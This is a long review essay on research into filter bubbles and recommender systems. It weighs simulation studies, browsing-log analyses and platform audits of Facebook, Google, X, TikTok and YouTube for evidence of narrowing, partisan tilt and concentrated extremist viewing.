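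Better predictions made the narrowing faster. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes sooner than two standard methods that had to learn by trial and error. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) reports a similar result for opinions. In its model, personalised recommendations favoured more extreme opinions, and how strongly they did so depended on how well the recommender worked. If these models are right, engineers who improve a feed's accuracy may make the problem worse.

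Exploration gave mixed results. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge, interests drifted to extremes faster, because the noise led it to items that were even more self-reinforcing than its usual choices. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The 10% reserve in the first example worked because that user's tastes could not change.

A steady supply of new items helped more, because it lets a platform limit how often it shows each item. The model applies to categories as well as to single items, so constant new uploads don't necessarily make video apps safe. A hundred new videos about knee surgery, for example, don't add a new category.

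This argument depends on the assumption that exposure increases interest. Jiang and colleagues also work through a simpler version in which the next level of interest is $(1+k)$ times the current one plus a constant $b$. If $k$ is 0.1, interest grows without limit for almost any starting point. If $k$ is −0.1, it settles at $10b$, however often the platform shows the item. The second case describes people who get used to what they see. In this theory, the recommender affects only how fast interests change, and the user's psychology determines whether they grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues had no data on which case is more common, and they point out that nobody can observe interests directly.

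### Users who become more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, kept users' tastes fixed and looked at many users together. Their simulated platform had 100 users and gained ten new items each round. Every user picked one item per round and never picked the same one twice. The choice depended on how much the user expected to like the item and on its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to look 6.3 times as good as the top item to be chosen over it. Chaney and colleagues report that their results also held with other position effects.

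Some recommenders were trained only once, while others were retrained every round on all the choices made so far. The feedback loop can repeat only with the retrained recommenders.

To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two users with 50 items each, 20 of them in common, have an overlap of 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with what it would have been under a perfect recommender.

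After a single round of training, pairs of users became slightly too alike and then drifted back. With retraining every round, all the recommenders except the random one pushed the overlap in users' choices above the ideal level, and it kept rising without giving users more value. The users who lost the most value tended to be those who had become most like their neighbours. The same thing happens in the cohort of 80 and 20, where people the system describes poorly end up with choices that suit someone else.

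But overlap also rose between users whom Chaney and colleagues had paired at random. This is hard to reconcile with Pariser's separate universes, in which strangers should have less and less in common. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) summarises work by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, who argue that filter bubbles and sameness are different things, and that a bubble can occur whether users differ a lot or a little. Chaney and colleagues' simulation supports the concern that a platform's users are all drawing on a smaller range of items, but not the expectation that they will split into camps.

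### When the network changes too

People on social networks also choose whom to follow, and recommendations influence those choices. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 users whose opinions ran from −1 to 1. In each round, a user sees posts from accounts they follow and up to ten recommended posts. The user ignores any post whose opinion is 0.45 or more away from their own, and their opinion moves towards the average of the remaining posts. Sometimes the user also drops an account they disagree with and follows one whose recommended post they agree with.

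One recommender chose the posts closest to the user's opinion. Another chose posts from accounts that shared many connections with the user, regardless of content. With the opinion-based recommender, the network typically split into like-minded clusters while opinions across the whole population were still mixed. Polarisation came later but was more intense. With the connection-based recommender, opinions usually polarised first. If clusters form before opinions polarise on real platforms too, individual feeds could become uniform well before an opinion survey showed any change.

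Reposting strengthened the clusters because the simulated users repost only what they agree with. It did not link the clusters, even though it carries posts beyond an author's own followers.

The model's rules guarantee part of this outcome. Whenever users change whom they follow, they replace an account they disagree with by one they agree with, so the network was almost certain to segregate. No user in the model follows an opponent out of curiosity or changes their mind after reading a view far from their own. The comparison between recommenders is therefore more informative than the fact that clusters formed.

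Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, ran simulations of 100 users over 50 rounds, switching recommendations on at either round 10 or round 40. The later start left a network with 10% less clustering, meaning that fewer of a user's contacts were connected to each other. Content was 9% more diverse, and engagement differed by less than 8%. Koley and Digrajkar attribute more than half of the effect on clustering to ties users had formed between groups before recommendations started, which survived afterward.

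This would be an easy remedy for a new platform, but the evidence for it is weak. Starting at round 40 also means 10 rounds of recommendations instead of 40, so a smaller effect is unsurprising. The difference in clustering shrank to 6% with 5,000 users, and with 10,000 it was no longer statistically significant. Here too, the model assumes that users prefer to follow people like themselves. When Koley and Digrajkar removed that preference, most of the extra clustering disappeared.

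### The objection: people narrow their own choices

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how people behave. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, cite work showing that a different model of how users choose can significantly change what a simulation predicts about diversity. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, give the example most damaging to the critics. In their model, users narrow their choices without recommendations, and recommendations widen them again.

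These users don't know how much they will like an item until they try it. When they try one, they also learn something about similar items, much as someone who watches *John Wick* learns what to expect from the sequel. Aridor and colleagues illustrate this with four items arranged in a circle. Items 1 and 3 are next to item 0, and item 2 is opposite it. At first the user expects a value of 0 from each item.

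Suppose she tries item 0 and it turns out to be worth 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from its two neighbours and 0.125 from item 2, so she picks a neighbour. If item 0 is worth −0.5 instead, she expects −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from item 2, which now looks better. But she is also less uncertain about the neighbours. The variance of their value is 0.75, against about 0.94 for item 2. A user who dislikes risk values each item at:

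$$\text{expected value} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma \times \text{variance}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly she dislikes uncertainty. If $\gamma$ is 2, a neighbour has a value of −1.00 and item 2 has a value of −1.06, so she chooses something similar to what she disliked because she is more certain of what she will get.

In the full simulation, each user made 20 choices from 200 items. Without recommendations, a user's successive choices became more and more similar. Recommendations weakened this effect because users learned about good items in areas they had not tried. But part of what they learned, how good an item is in general, was the same for everyone, so users converged on the same items even as each person's range widened.

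Aridor and colleagues built the model to explain why, in a 2014 study of film choices by Nguyen and colleagues, even users who ignored recommendations narrowed their choices over time. If people behave this way, a feed that is 97% topic A doesn't by itself show that the recommender caused the narrowing, because the user might have reached the same mix without it.

### The reply: put the loop back in

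Critics can answer that this recommender is very unlike those platforms use. It starts with perfectly accurate information about how good each item is in general, and it also has access to every user's beliefs. It never learns from clicks, so the model contains no feedback loop and can't show that the loop is harmless. Its output is also only advice, so users can choose any item they have not yet tried, whereas someone scrolling through a feed chooses among the items the ranking put there.

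Barlacchi and colleagues modeled the feedback loop between users' choices and recommendations. They started from the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated what these people would choose next. For each choice, the simulated user picks from a recommended list with a certain probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender retrains on these choices at regular intervals.

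At the end of the simulation, users with higher adoption rates had more varied consumption, which agrees with Aridor and colleagues. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate constant and followed users over time, each person's variety declined with every recommender they tested and on both datasets. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

That conclusion is too strong, because the adoption rate mostly affected the level of diversity and had little effect on its decline. Suppose a heavy user of recommendations goes from 60 product categories to 50, and a light user from 50 to 40. Both have narrowed, but the heavy user has more variety at every point. Testing for a filter bubble means comparing more and less personalisation at the same point in time, and here more personalisation went with more variety.

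The decline over time may have another cause. When the simulated users choose independently, 40% of their options come from the items they have consumed most often and another 40% from items that are popular with everyone. Users who choose from such a list will tend to pick the same items again, with or without a recommender.

The critics' case is strongest where people choose little for themselves. An Amazon customer can search for a kettle and a Last.fm user can look up a band, and these searches give the system some evidence of their interests that doesn't depend on its recommendations. On a video feed, nearly all the evidence comes from how people respond to videos the system selected. None of these simulations uses data from such a feed.

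## The view that people's own choices do most of the narrowing

Researchers who doubt the filter bubble mostly start from records of what people read, not from simulations. They argue that people left to themselves return to a few favourite sites, and that when people's reading leans to one side, it is mainly because they prefer that side. The tendency to choose political information that agrees with one's beliefs is called selective exposure, and psychologists were writing about it in the 1950s, long before recommender systems.

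### Bruns's case against the filter bubble

*Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) gives the fullest statement of this view. Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, complains that neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined their terms, so every study has had its own definition and the results are hard to compare. He proposes that an echo chamber forms when people choose to connect mainly with one another, for instance by following each other, and a filter bubble when they choose to communicate mainly with one another. Both must exclude outsiders, so people who prefer news they agree with are in one only if they also avoid everything else.

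Bruns finds little sign that people are cut off from opposing views. In a 2016 Pew survey, only 23% of American Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their politics. More than a quarter of social media users had blocked or unfriended someone over political posts, which they would have had little reason to do if an algorithm had already hidden those posts. Bruns also cites a 2011 finding that readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the New York Times or similar outlets. He concludes that the filter that matters is "in our heads", because people see the other side's arguments and reject them.

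Bruns's definitions make the case look easier than it is. Both cover only users' choices, so a platform could hide half of what a person's friends post, as Pariser feared, without creating a filter bubble in his sense. Bruns also asks how Facebook's algorithm could tell which friends share a user's politics when most people's friends are so mixed. This is not much of an obstacle, since the French model in the previous section learned users' politics from only the links they shared.

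The survey and the extremists' reading habits are better evidence. They suggest that few people stop seeing opposing views altogether, though personalisation could still greatly reduce how much they see of them.

### What search and social media add

For many people, the alternative to a personalised feed is visiting the same news website every day. In the Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news diets*, Fletcher and Nielsen describe a month of web-tracking data that YouGov collected from British computers in March and April 2017. The BBC accounted for almost half the stories that people reached directly, but only about 15 to 20% of those they reached through search engines, social media or news aggregators. The more people used these services, the more evenly they spread their reading across outlets.

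Curious people may simply use more of everything. To check, Fletcher and Nielsen split the month into weeks and compared each person's weeks with one another. In weeks when people used search, social media or aggregators more than usual, their news was more varied than usual, and in weeks with more direct visits it was less varied. Age and education can't explain this, because they don't change from week to week. A big news event could still explain it, if it sent people both to Google and to more outlets.

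The proposed mechanism is that anyone who types in the Guardian's address gets the Guardian, whereas someone who searches for a story often clicks one of the top results, whoever published it. Fletcher and Nielsen suspect that search companies also vary their results on purpose to keep people coming back. Other platforms have the same commercial motive. As in the two-topic example from the previous section, a little variety may lose few clicks, which is worthwhile if it stops bored users from leaving.

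The gain was modest, since the median person used just three of the 21 outlets tracked. It also brought in more partisan outlets, on both left and right, because people who leave the BBC for a wider range of British news end up reading papers that take sides.

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, found something similar in the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read online news. Search and social media were associated with greater ideological distance between people, but also with more exposure to each person's less preferred side. Both can happen at once. In a hypothetical example, two people read only the same centrist site, so there is no distance between them and neither sees partisan news. They then switch to social media, where one reads 70% left-wing and 30% right-wing articles and the other does the reverse.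 They are now further apart, but each sees more of the other side. Most of the news reading in the study came from direct visits to the home pages of favourite, typically mainstream outlets, which limited the effect any algorithm could have.

In *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) analysed a very large set of web clicks and found that people collectively reached a significantly narrower range of sources through social media than through search. This doesn't conflict with the British result, which used direct visits as its baseline.

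### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

The study of feeds that sceptics cite most often is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), by Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. They used six months of data on 10.1 million American users who had declared their politics. They counted "cross-cutting" stories, those that appeal mainly to the other side, among the stories users' friends shared, those the ranking algorithm then put in the News Feed, and those users clicked.

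Ranking made conservatives 5% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than a congenial one, and liberals 8% less likely. Among stories in their feeds, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting one, and liberals 6% less likely. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limits exposure more than ranking does. That is clearly true of conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than choice.

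Compared with a random selection of news, friendship, ranking and clicks together cut cross-cutting stories by more than a quarter for conservatives and by nearly half for liberals. For liberals, friendship accounts for all but a small part of that reduction. Whether friendship counts as people's own choice is debatable. People choose their friends, but few choose them for their politics, and Facebook suggests some of them.

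Both sides of the argument have cited the same numbers. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites them as support for the filter bubble, on the grounds that ranking and self-selection both contributed. The two sides disagree about whether a reduction of 5 to 8% is large enough to be called a filter bubble. The reduction might be larger now that there is more content to rank, or smaller among users who don't declare their politics.

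### What Google shows and what people open

Click records alone don't show what a person saw and ignored. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a browser extension to save the results pages that volunteers saw during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. They collected about 105,000 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 from 459 people in 2020, and also recorded which results these people opened and what else they visited.

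They scored each news site by who shared it in a large panel of Twitter users, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

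For scale, 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Google showed the two groups nearly the same mix of sites, but the groups then picked different ones. Even the small differences in what Google showed mostly disappeared after Robertson and colleagues accounted for what people searched for and traits such as age.

In *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results*, Bruns, Angus and colleagues (2025) eliminated differences in search wording by having nearly 1,000 Australians install a plug-in that ran the same preset searches on their computers for ten months in 2021 and 2022. They compared pairs of ranked lists using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same results in the same order. For searches on Scott Morrison, then prime minister, the average in October 2021 was 0.91. The main exceptions were practical results, such as local vaccination centres for the search "vaccine".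 Pariser's two friends, who got different pages for "BP", seem to have been unusual.

Bruns and colleagues regard the idea that search engines put people in individual filter bubbles as "thoroughly disproven". That seems fair for identical searches on mainstream subjects, but the plug-in could not search for conspiracy theories, because the terms would have entered the volunteers' own search histories. People also word their searches differently, and someone who asks "are vaccines harmful?" may get different results from someone who asks how often to get vaccinated. The team is now testing such variations with artificial users. If the wording turns out to matter most, the narrowing would again be due to the person.

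### Whether news diets narrow over time

Low personalisation at one moment doesn't rule out the gradual narrowing that critics fear most. In *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026) tested for this narrowing using browsing histories donated by 179 people in the Netherlands and covering about a year. They compared news that people reached directly with news they reached through routes such as search and social media. They measured the variety of outlets and the variety of topics, judging topic variety by how much the articles a person read differed in meaning. Reading five outlets' reports of the same football match, for example, would increase outlet variety but barely change topic variety.

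Comparing heavy and light users of social media can mislead here. Suppose Anna gets most of her news from social media and reads three outlets in a typical month, but four in a month when she uses it more than usual. Ben rarely uses it and reads six outlets, or seven when he uses it more. Comparing Anna with Ben makes social media look narrowing, yet for each of them it adds an outlet. Kiddle and colleagues used models that keep the two comparisons apart. A simple model of this kind is:

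$$D_{it} = a_i + b\,(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i) + c\,\bar{x}_i + d\,t + e\,t\,(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i)$$

Here $D_{it}$ is the diversity of person $i$'s news in period $t$, $x_{it}$ is how much of it arrives through social media, and $\bar{x}_i$ is that person's average over the year. $b$ measures how much diversity extra use adds for the same person, while $c$ reflects differences between people like Anna and Ben. If the platform narrows what it offers as it learns about the user, $e$ should be negative, because extra use adds less diversity over time.

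Search and social media increased the variety of outlets and topics compared with the same person's direct visits. The gain in outlet variety partly shrank over the year, an effect that Kiddle and colleagues call moderate. They found no difference between the routes in how topic diversity changed over time. They also found that comparisons between people could hide opposite patterns within each person, as with Anna and Ben.

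The loss of outlets is the closest thing to a filter bubble in any of these browsing records, though a mild one. The histories can't show what caused it. Google may have learned which outlets a person opens, or the person may have found favourites and started looking for them in the results. The result for topics is harder for the critics to explain, because a loop like the one in the two-topic example should narrow topics first. Still, with only 179 people, the study could have missed a slow decline.

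Longer-term data support the same conclusion. Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization of news diets over time*, analysed the Google browsing logs of 618 Hungarians from January 2018 to February 2023. They compared the share of government supporters in each news site's audience with the share in the whole panel, then averaged the differences across sites, weighted by traffic. The average fluctuated without a lasting rise. Audiences were slightly more divided for political articles than for news in general. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, found a stronger version of that pattern in Europe and the United States. But news made up less than 5% of the Hungarians' page visits.

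### Choices from a menu

The obvious weakness of this argument is that people choose from what software shows them. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports evidence for both sides. People who reached news sites through Google were more politically mixed than those who came by other routes, as the sceptics would expect. But a result's rank influenced what people picked more than whether they knew the source did. If that is typical, calling a click the user's choice overstates how much the user decided.

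Sceptics can reply that Robertson and colleagues recorded what people were shown as well as what they clicked, and that what people were shown was less partisan than what they chose. This is a good answer for Google. It works less well for the largest gap in their table, the one for all browsing, because those visits include pages that people reached from Facebook and Twitter, so other companies' algorithms may explain some of that gap.

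A randomised experiment shows how much the options a site presents can affect what people read. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 Washington Post readers who searched the newspaper's site in October and early November 2024. Some got the usual list of results, and others also got an AI-written answer above it, citing up to five articles. Readers with the AI answers took in 69% more information on widely read topics, so they had more in common. Their news was also spread over the equivalent of 5.6 topics, compared with 4.6 for the other readers.

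Most of this broadening came from the AI answers. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the spread of topics for each reader was not significantly different. They also found no evidence that readers with AI answers had searched for less popular topics. The software therefore broadened what people saw, contrary to Pariser's prediction, with no sign that their interests had changed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people's own choices cause most of the narrowing.

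Browsing records also miss much of what people see. The British study and Robertson's covered only computers. The Hungarian logs include some mobile browsing but leave out apps and the browsers built into them. None of these datasets would record political videos that someone watched in the TikTok app. *What News Do People Get on Social Media?* avoids this problem by using data that 472 Americans donated from their social media accounts. Their exposure to misinformation was more likely to come from their active selection of low-quality sources than from friends or algorithms alone. They were also willing to engage with sources from the other side, as long as their friends couldn't see it.

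The age of the evidence is a more serious problem. When Bakshy and colleagues studied Facebook, they could trace political news to the friends who had shared it. X's For You feed now also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and following matters even less on TikTok. People's choices about whom to follow can't account for most of the narrowing in a feed that is largely selected without using those choices.

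A sceptic could answer that a feed less tied to friends might even let in more opposing views, since friends were the biggest filter for Facebook's liberals. This is possible, but browsing records can't settle it, and testing it would take bots that replay users' histories or experiments on the platforms themselves.

Even if people do most of the narrowing today, a more partisan recommender could still do harm. In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) built working news recommenders and tested them on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender that favoured users' own politics made moderates more polarised in their opinions, though not more hostile to the other side. A politically balanced version made German moderates less hostile than a random selection of news did, but it made people at the extremes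 more hostile.

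## The view that feeds tilt everyone and harm a minority

Researchers who suspect a tilt look for a shift that all users share, and for serious harm to a minority too small to show up in an average. Critics and sceptics disagree about who narrows a person's feed, but both mostly look for damage in each user's range of views or in how far apart users are.

### Telling a bubble from a tilt

Suppose that without a recommender, conservative posts would make up 10% of what one user sees and 50% of what another sees. A filter bubble might push those shares further apart, to 5% and 60%, while a tilt might raise both, to 14% and 54%.

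The bubble widens the gap between the two users from 40 points to 55. The tilt leaves the gap at 40 and adds four points to both. If $d_1$ is the change for the more liberal user and $d_2$ the change for the more conservative one, two numbers separate the effects:

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{d_1+d_2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{widening} = d_2-d_1$$

The bubble case has a tilt of 2.5 points and a widening of 15, while the tilt case has a tilt of 4 points and no widening. Real feeds can mix the two patterns.

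An auditor who measures only the variety in each feed can mistake a tilt for an improvement. The first user's feed is more politically mixed at 14% than at 10%, so it scores better on that measure, even though the platform has shifted both users towards one side.

Twitter's algorithmic feed in early 2023 looked much more like a tilt than a bubble. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same people at the same time. Right-leaning accounts reached more Democrats, more Republicans and more Independents through the algorithmic feed. But that feed was less sorted by party, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no sorting, compared with 0.15 for the chronological feed.

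Users also saw more of the same few accounts in the algorithmic feed. In a group of 376 people, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, 94 had posts by Elon Musk in their chronological feed and 179 had them in their algorithmic feed. Posts by the Associated Press appeared in the chronological feeds of 52 people and the algorithmic feeds of 12.

### Two audits of the 2024 election

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used test accounts to look for both effects. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever the For You page played. A few in Georgia skipped the partisan videos. The 323 successful runs collected more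 than 280,000 recommendations between 30 April and 11 November 2024. A majority vote of three language models determined the classification of each video with an English transcript.

The trained accounts got more videos from their own side than the untrained ones did, as the filter-bubble theory predicts. But the share of videos that matched an account's politics was about 11.5 percentage points higher for Republican accounts than for Democratic ones, and the share from the opposing side was about 7.5 points higher for Democratic accounts.

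Ibrahim and colleagues scored each account from −1 (all its partisan videos favour Democrats) to 1 (all favour Republicans). If TikTok had treated the parties symmetrically, the average scores of the Democratic and Republican accounts would have added up to zero. Instead they added up to 0.19, which puts the midpoint between the groups about 0.1 to the Republican side of zero. The Democratic accounts still saw more Democratic than Republican videos, but TikTok pulled them towards their own side less strongly than it pulled the Republican accounts towards theirs.

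Attacks accounted for almost all of the difference between Democratic and Republican accounts in how often they saw opposing videos. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%. The rates for videos praising the other party were nearly equal, at 2.9% and 2.3%. Sunstein wanted citizens to encounter arguments they had not chosen, but repeated attacks on their own party serve that aim poorly.

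For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 test accounts on X from early October to 19 November 2024. Thirty followed nobody, like a newly registered user. The others followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of news outlets and politicians. None of the accounts liked or clicked on anything. Ye and colleagues examined only posts from accounts that the test accounts did not follow, and gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed.

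X's default recommendations to the new accounts leaned right. Among the 20 authors it recommended to them most, right-leaning ones had 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones had 13%. Among the top 100, the gap was smaller, at 31% to 21%. Balanced accounts got a roughly even mix. Partisan accounts got mostly authors from their own side, although these accounts followed only about 14 others, most of them moderate.

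Both audits therefore found that feeds reinforce the leaning they detect and that something in them favours the right. On TikTok, the rightward skew persisted after hundreds of partisan videos, whereas on X it appeared when the system knew almost nothing about the user, and following a few accounts was enough to override it. X even boosted like-minded authors slightly more for left-leaning accounts (37%) than for right-leaning ones (30%). The lack of clicks may matter, since the accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran did like and follow, and the rightward tilt appeared on both sides.

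Researchers could not switch the recommender off in either audit, so neither shows what the same accounts would have seen without it. The direction of the tilt also differs between platforms. Yasir Zaki, who worked on the TikTok audit, says in PsyPost's *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds* that an earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning bias.

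### Posts that clash with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' values with the values in the posts X chose for them. Based on this research, several news outlets reported in August 2026 that X promotes enraging posts, especially to Democrats, which is slightly different from what the paper measured.

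In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that saved their For You feed and their feed of followed accounts. They also filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model scored the values expressed in each post. Epstein and colleagues then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

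They used rank correlation to compare the results with each user's own values. A correlation of 1 would mean that X boosts values in the order the user ranks them, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values X boosted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X boosted, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
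| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.30 for both parties. X then picked the ones that matched less well, though the effect was modest for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

X boosted posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring or about protecting nature. These effects appear to be averages over the whole sample. If so, the gap between the parties is a tilt, because the same effects suit Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

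Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Only 6.8% of the interactions they recorded were replies, but the ranking code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 2% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 54% chance of a like. A Democrat who argues under a post about mass deportation may therefore get more posts like it. Such a feedback loop fills the feed with posts the user objects to, which is nearly the opposite of what Pariser feared.

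The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 interactions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs causal testing. They also don't know why Democrats fare worse. Epstein told Gault (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X might have more right-wing content, or Democrats might be quicker to engage with posts they disagree with.

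### The few who watch the most

The other half of this view concerns people at the extremes. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. They used a browser extension that saved both the videos people watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, such as a white nationalist's, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on these videos.

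An average hides this almost completely. People who watched any extremist video spent a mean of 8.1 minutes a week on them, or about 30 seconds a week across the whole sample. But the figures imply that the heaviest 0.6% of the sample averaged over an hour a week, and everyone else about six seconds. That 0.6% is roughly seven people, so the exact share is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues put the upper end of the range at 4.6%.

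Many participants had answered questions about their attitudes in 2018, two years before the recording. Those who had scored high on hostile sexism, a measure of resentment towards women, spent far more time watching extremist videos. The researchers' model predicts about five seconds a week for someone with the lowest score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 minutes to almost 6 hours. Racial resentment also predicted more viewing, but not after the researchers accounted for hostile sexism.

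Chen and colleagues also looked for rabbit holes. They counted a case only if someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and was not subscribed to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants, and for 1% of participants the path ended at an extremist channel. Both shares are small, but 1% of an audience of 100 million would be a million people.

The same problem affects experiments on the effects of feeds. Suppose a feed raises hostility by two points on a ten-point scale in 1% of users and has no effect on the rest, so the average rises by 0.02 points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 2, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If researchers could recruit only from the vulnerable 1%, fewer than 20 per group would be enough. Measures like the 2018 survey are valuable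 because they suggest whom to recruit.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a feed moves liberals one point to the left and an equal number of conservatives one point to the right, its average effect is zero, so finding no average effect doesn't rule out a bubble.

### News, supply and changing algorithms

A tilt doesn't have to come from the recommender. In July 2024, Donald Trump survived a shooting and Joe Biden withdrew from the race, and any feed would have filled with videos about both. But news like this should skew a feed only briefly, and the skew on TikTok stayed fairly stable over the 27 weeks. It would be harder to rule out that the campaign gave Republicans better material throughout.

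The supply of posts is a more serious alternative explanation. If most of the popular political videos on TikTok are Republican, a recommender with no political preference will show more Republican videos. Ibrahim and colleagues describe their tests of this most fully in an earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). The 50 largest Republican channels had more followers than the 50 largest Democratic channels (87 million against 67 million) but fewer likes (1.8 billion against 2.6 billion). The researchers built 48 models that chose videos in proportion to public measures such as likes, comments, shares and followers. Most of the models predicted a Democratic skew, and none came close to the actual Republican skew.

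They also considered whether Democrats might engage more with the other side's videos, but found no sign of this in a sample of comments. A hidden measure of popularity could explain the result only if it differed between the parties by 98 times as much as likes do.

These tests weaken the objection but don't remove it. TikTok ranks videos partly by whether people finish them, which outsiders can't see. It also bases its predictions for a test account on the real users that account resembles, so if real Democrats watch attacks on their party to the end, the Democratic test accounts will get those attacks too. The training may have added to the imbalance. Of the 12 Democratic channels, 8 belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones were mostly independent creators, so TikTok could have grouped the two sets of accounts with quite different users. The 2025 version called its finding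 a bias in TikTok's algorithm, but the 2026 version says the data can't show whether the cause is the algorithm, the supply of videos or something else.

The research on X accounts for supply better. For each user, Epstein and colleagues compared only posts from accounts that the user followed, so a surplus of right-wing posts elsewhere on X can't explain which of these posts the ranking favoured. The Twitter data from 2023 also suggest how a tilt can arise without any political rule. Agitating material made up 30% of right-leaning accounts' posts on average, against 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk also replied to or reposted right-leaning accounts more. After *Rabble-Rousers* adjusted for such differences, leaning right was no longer associated with extra reach, though leaning left was still associated with a loss. Ranking that rewards agitation will favour whichever side supplies more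 of it, and may encourage creators to produce more.

Platforms also keep changing their algorithms. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says the company has since cut enraging posts by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). No outside audit has confirmed this. The rightward tilt on X has persisted through some changes, appearing in February 2023, in a field experiment later that year and again in the autumn of 2024. But all of these results predate the system that X released in January 2026. If a tilt can point left on YouTube and right on TikTok, the theory predicts only that users will move together, so researchers have to measure the direction separately for each platform and period.

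### Whether concentrated viewing is just demand

Sceptics can cite Chen's results to argue that YouTube gave a few people what they were already looking for. The heaviest viewers held resentful attitudes before the recording began, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of such channels. About half of the visits to extremist videos came through links on other sites.

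Timing is the main weakness of this argument. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline videos, and the 2018 survey came after years of the older system. Chen and colleagues warn that recommendations may already have introduced some viewers to these channels and deepened their resentment. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* likewise treats subscriptions as evidence of personal preference, but says recommendations may have first led viewers to the channels.

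A platform can also intensify demand it didn't create. When participants watched an extremist video on YouTube, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to more extremist videos, whereas people watching mainstream news or ordinary videos almost never saw such recommendations. YouTube's advertising system could also pay the creators of extremist channels. Chen and colleagues measured only viewing, so their data can't show how much harm the extra videos did.

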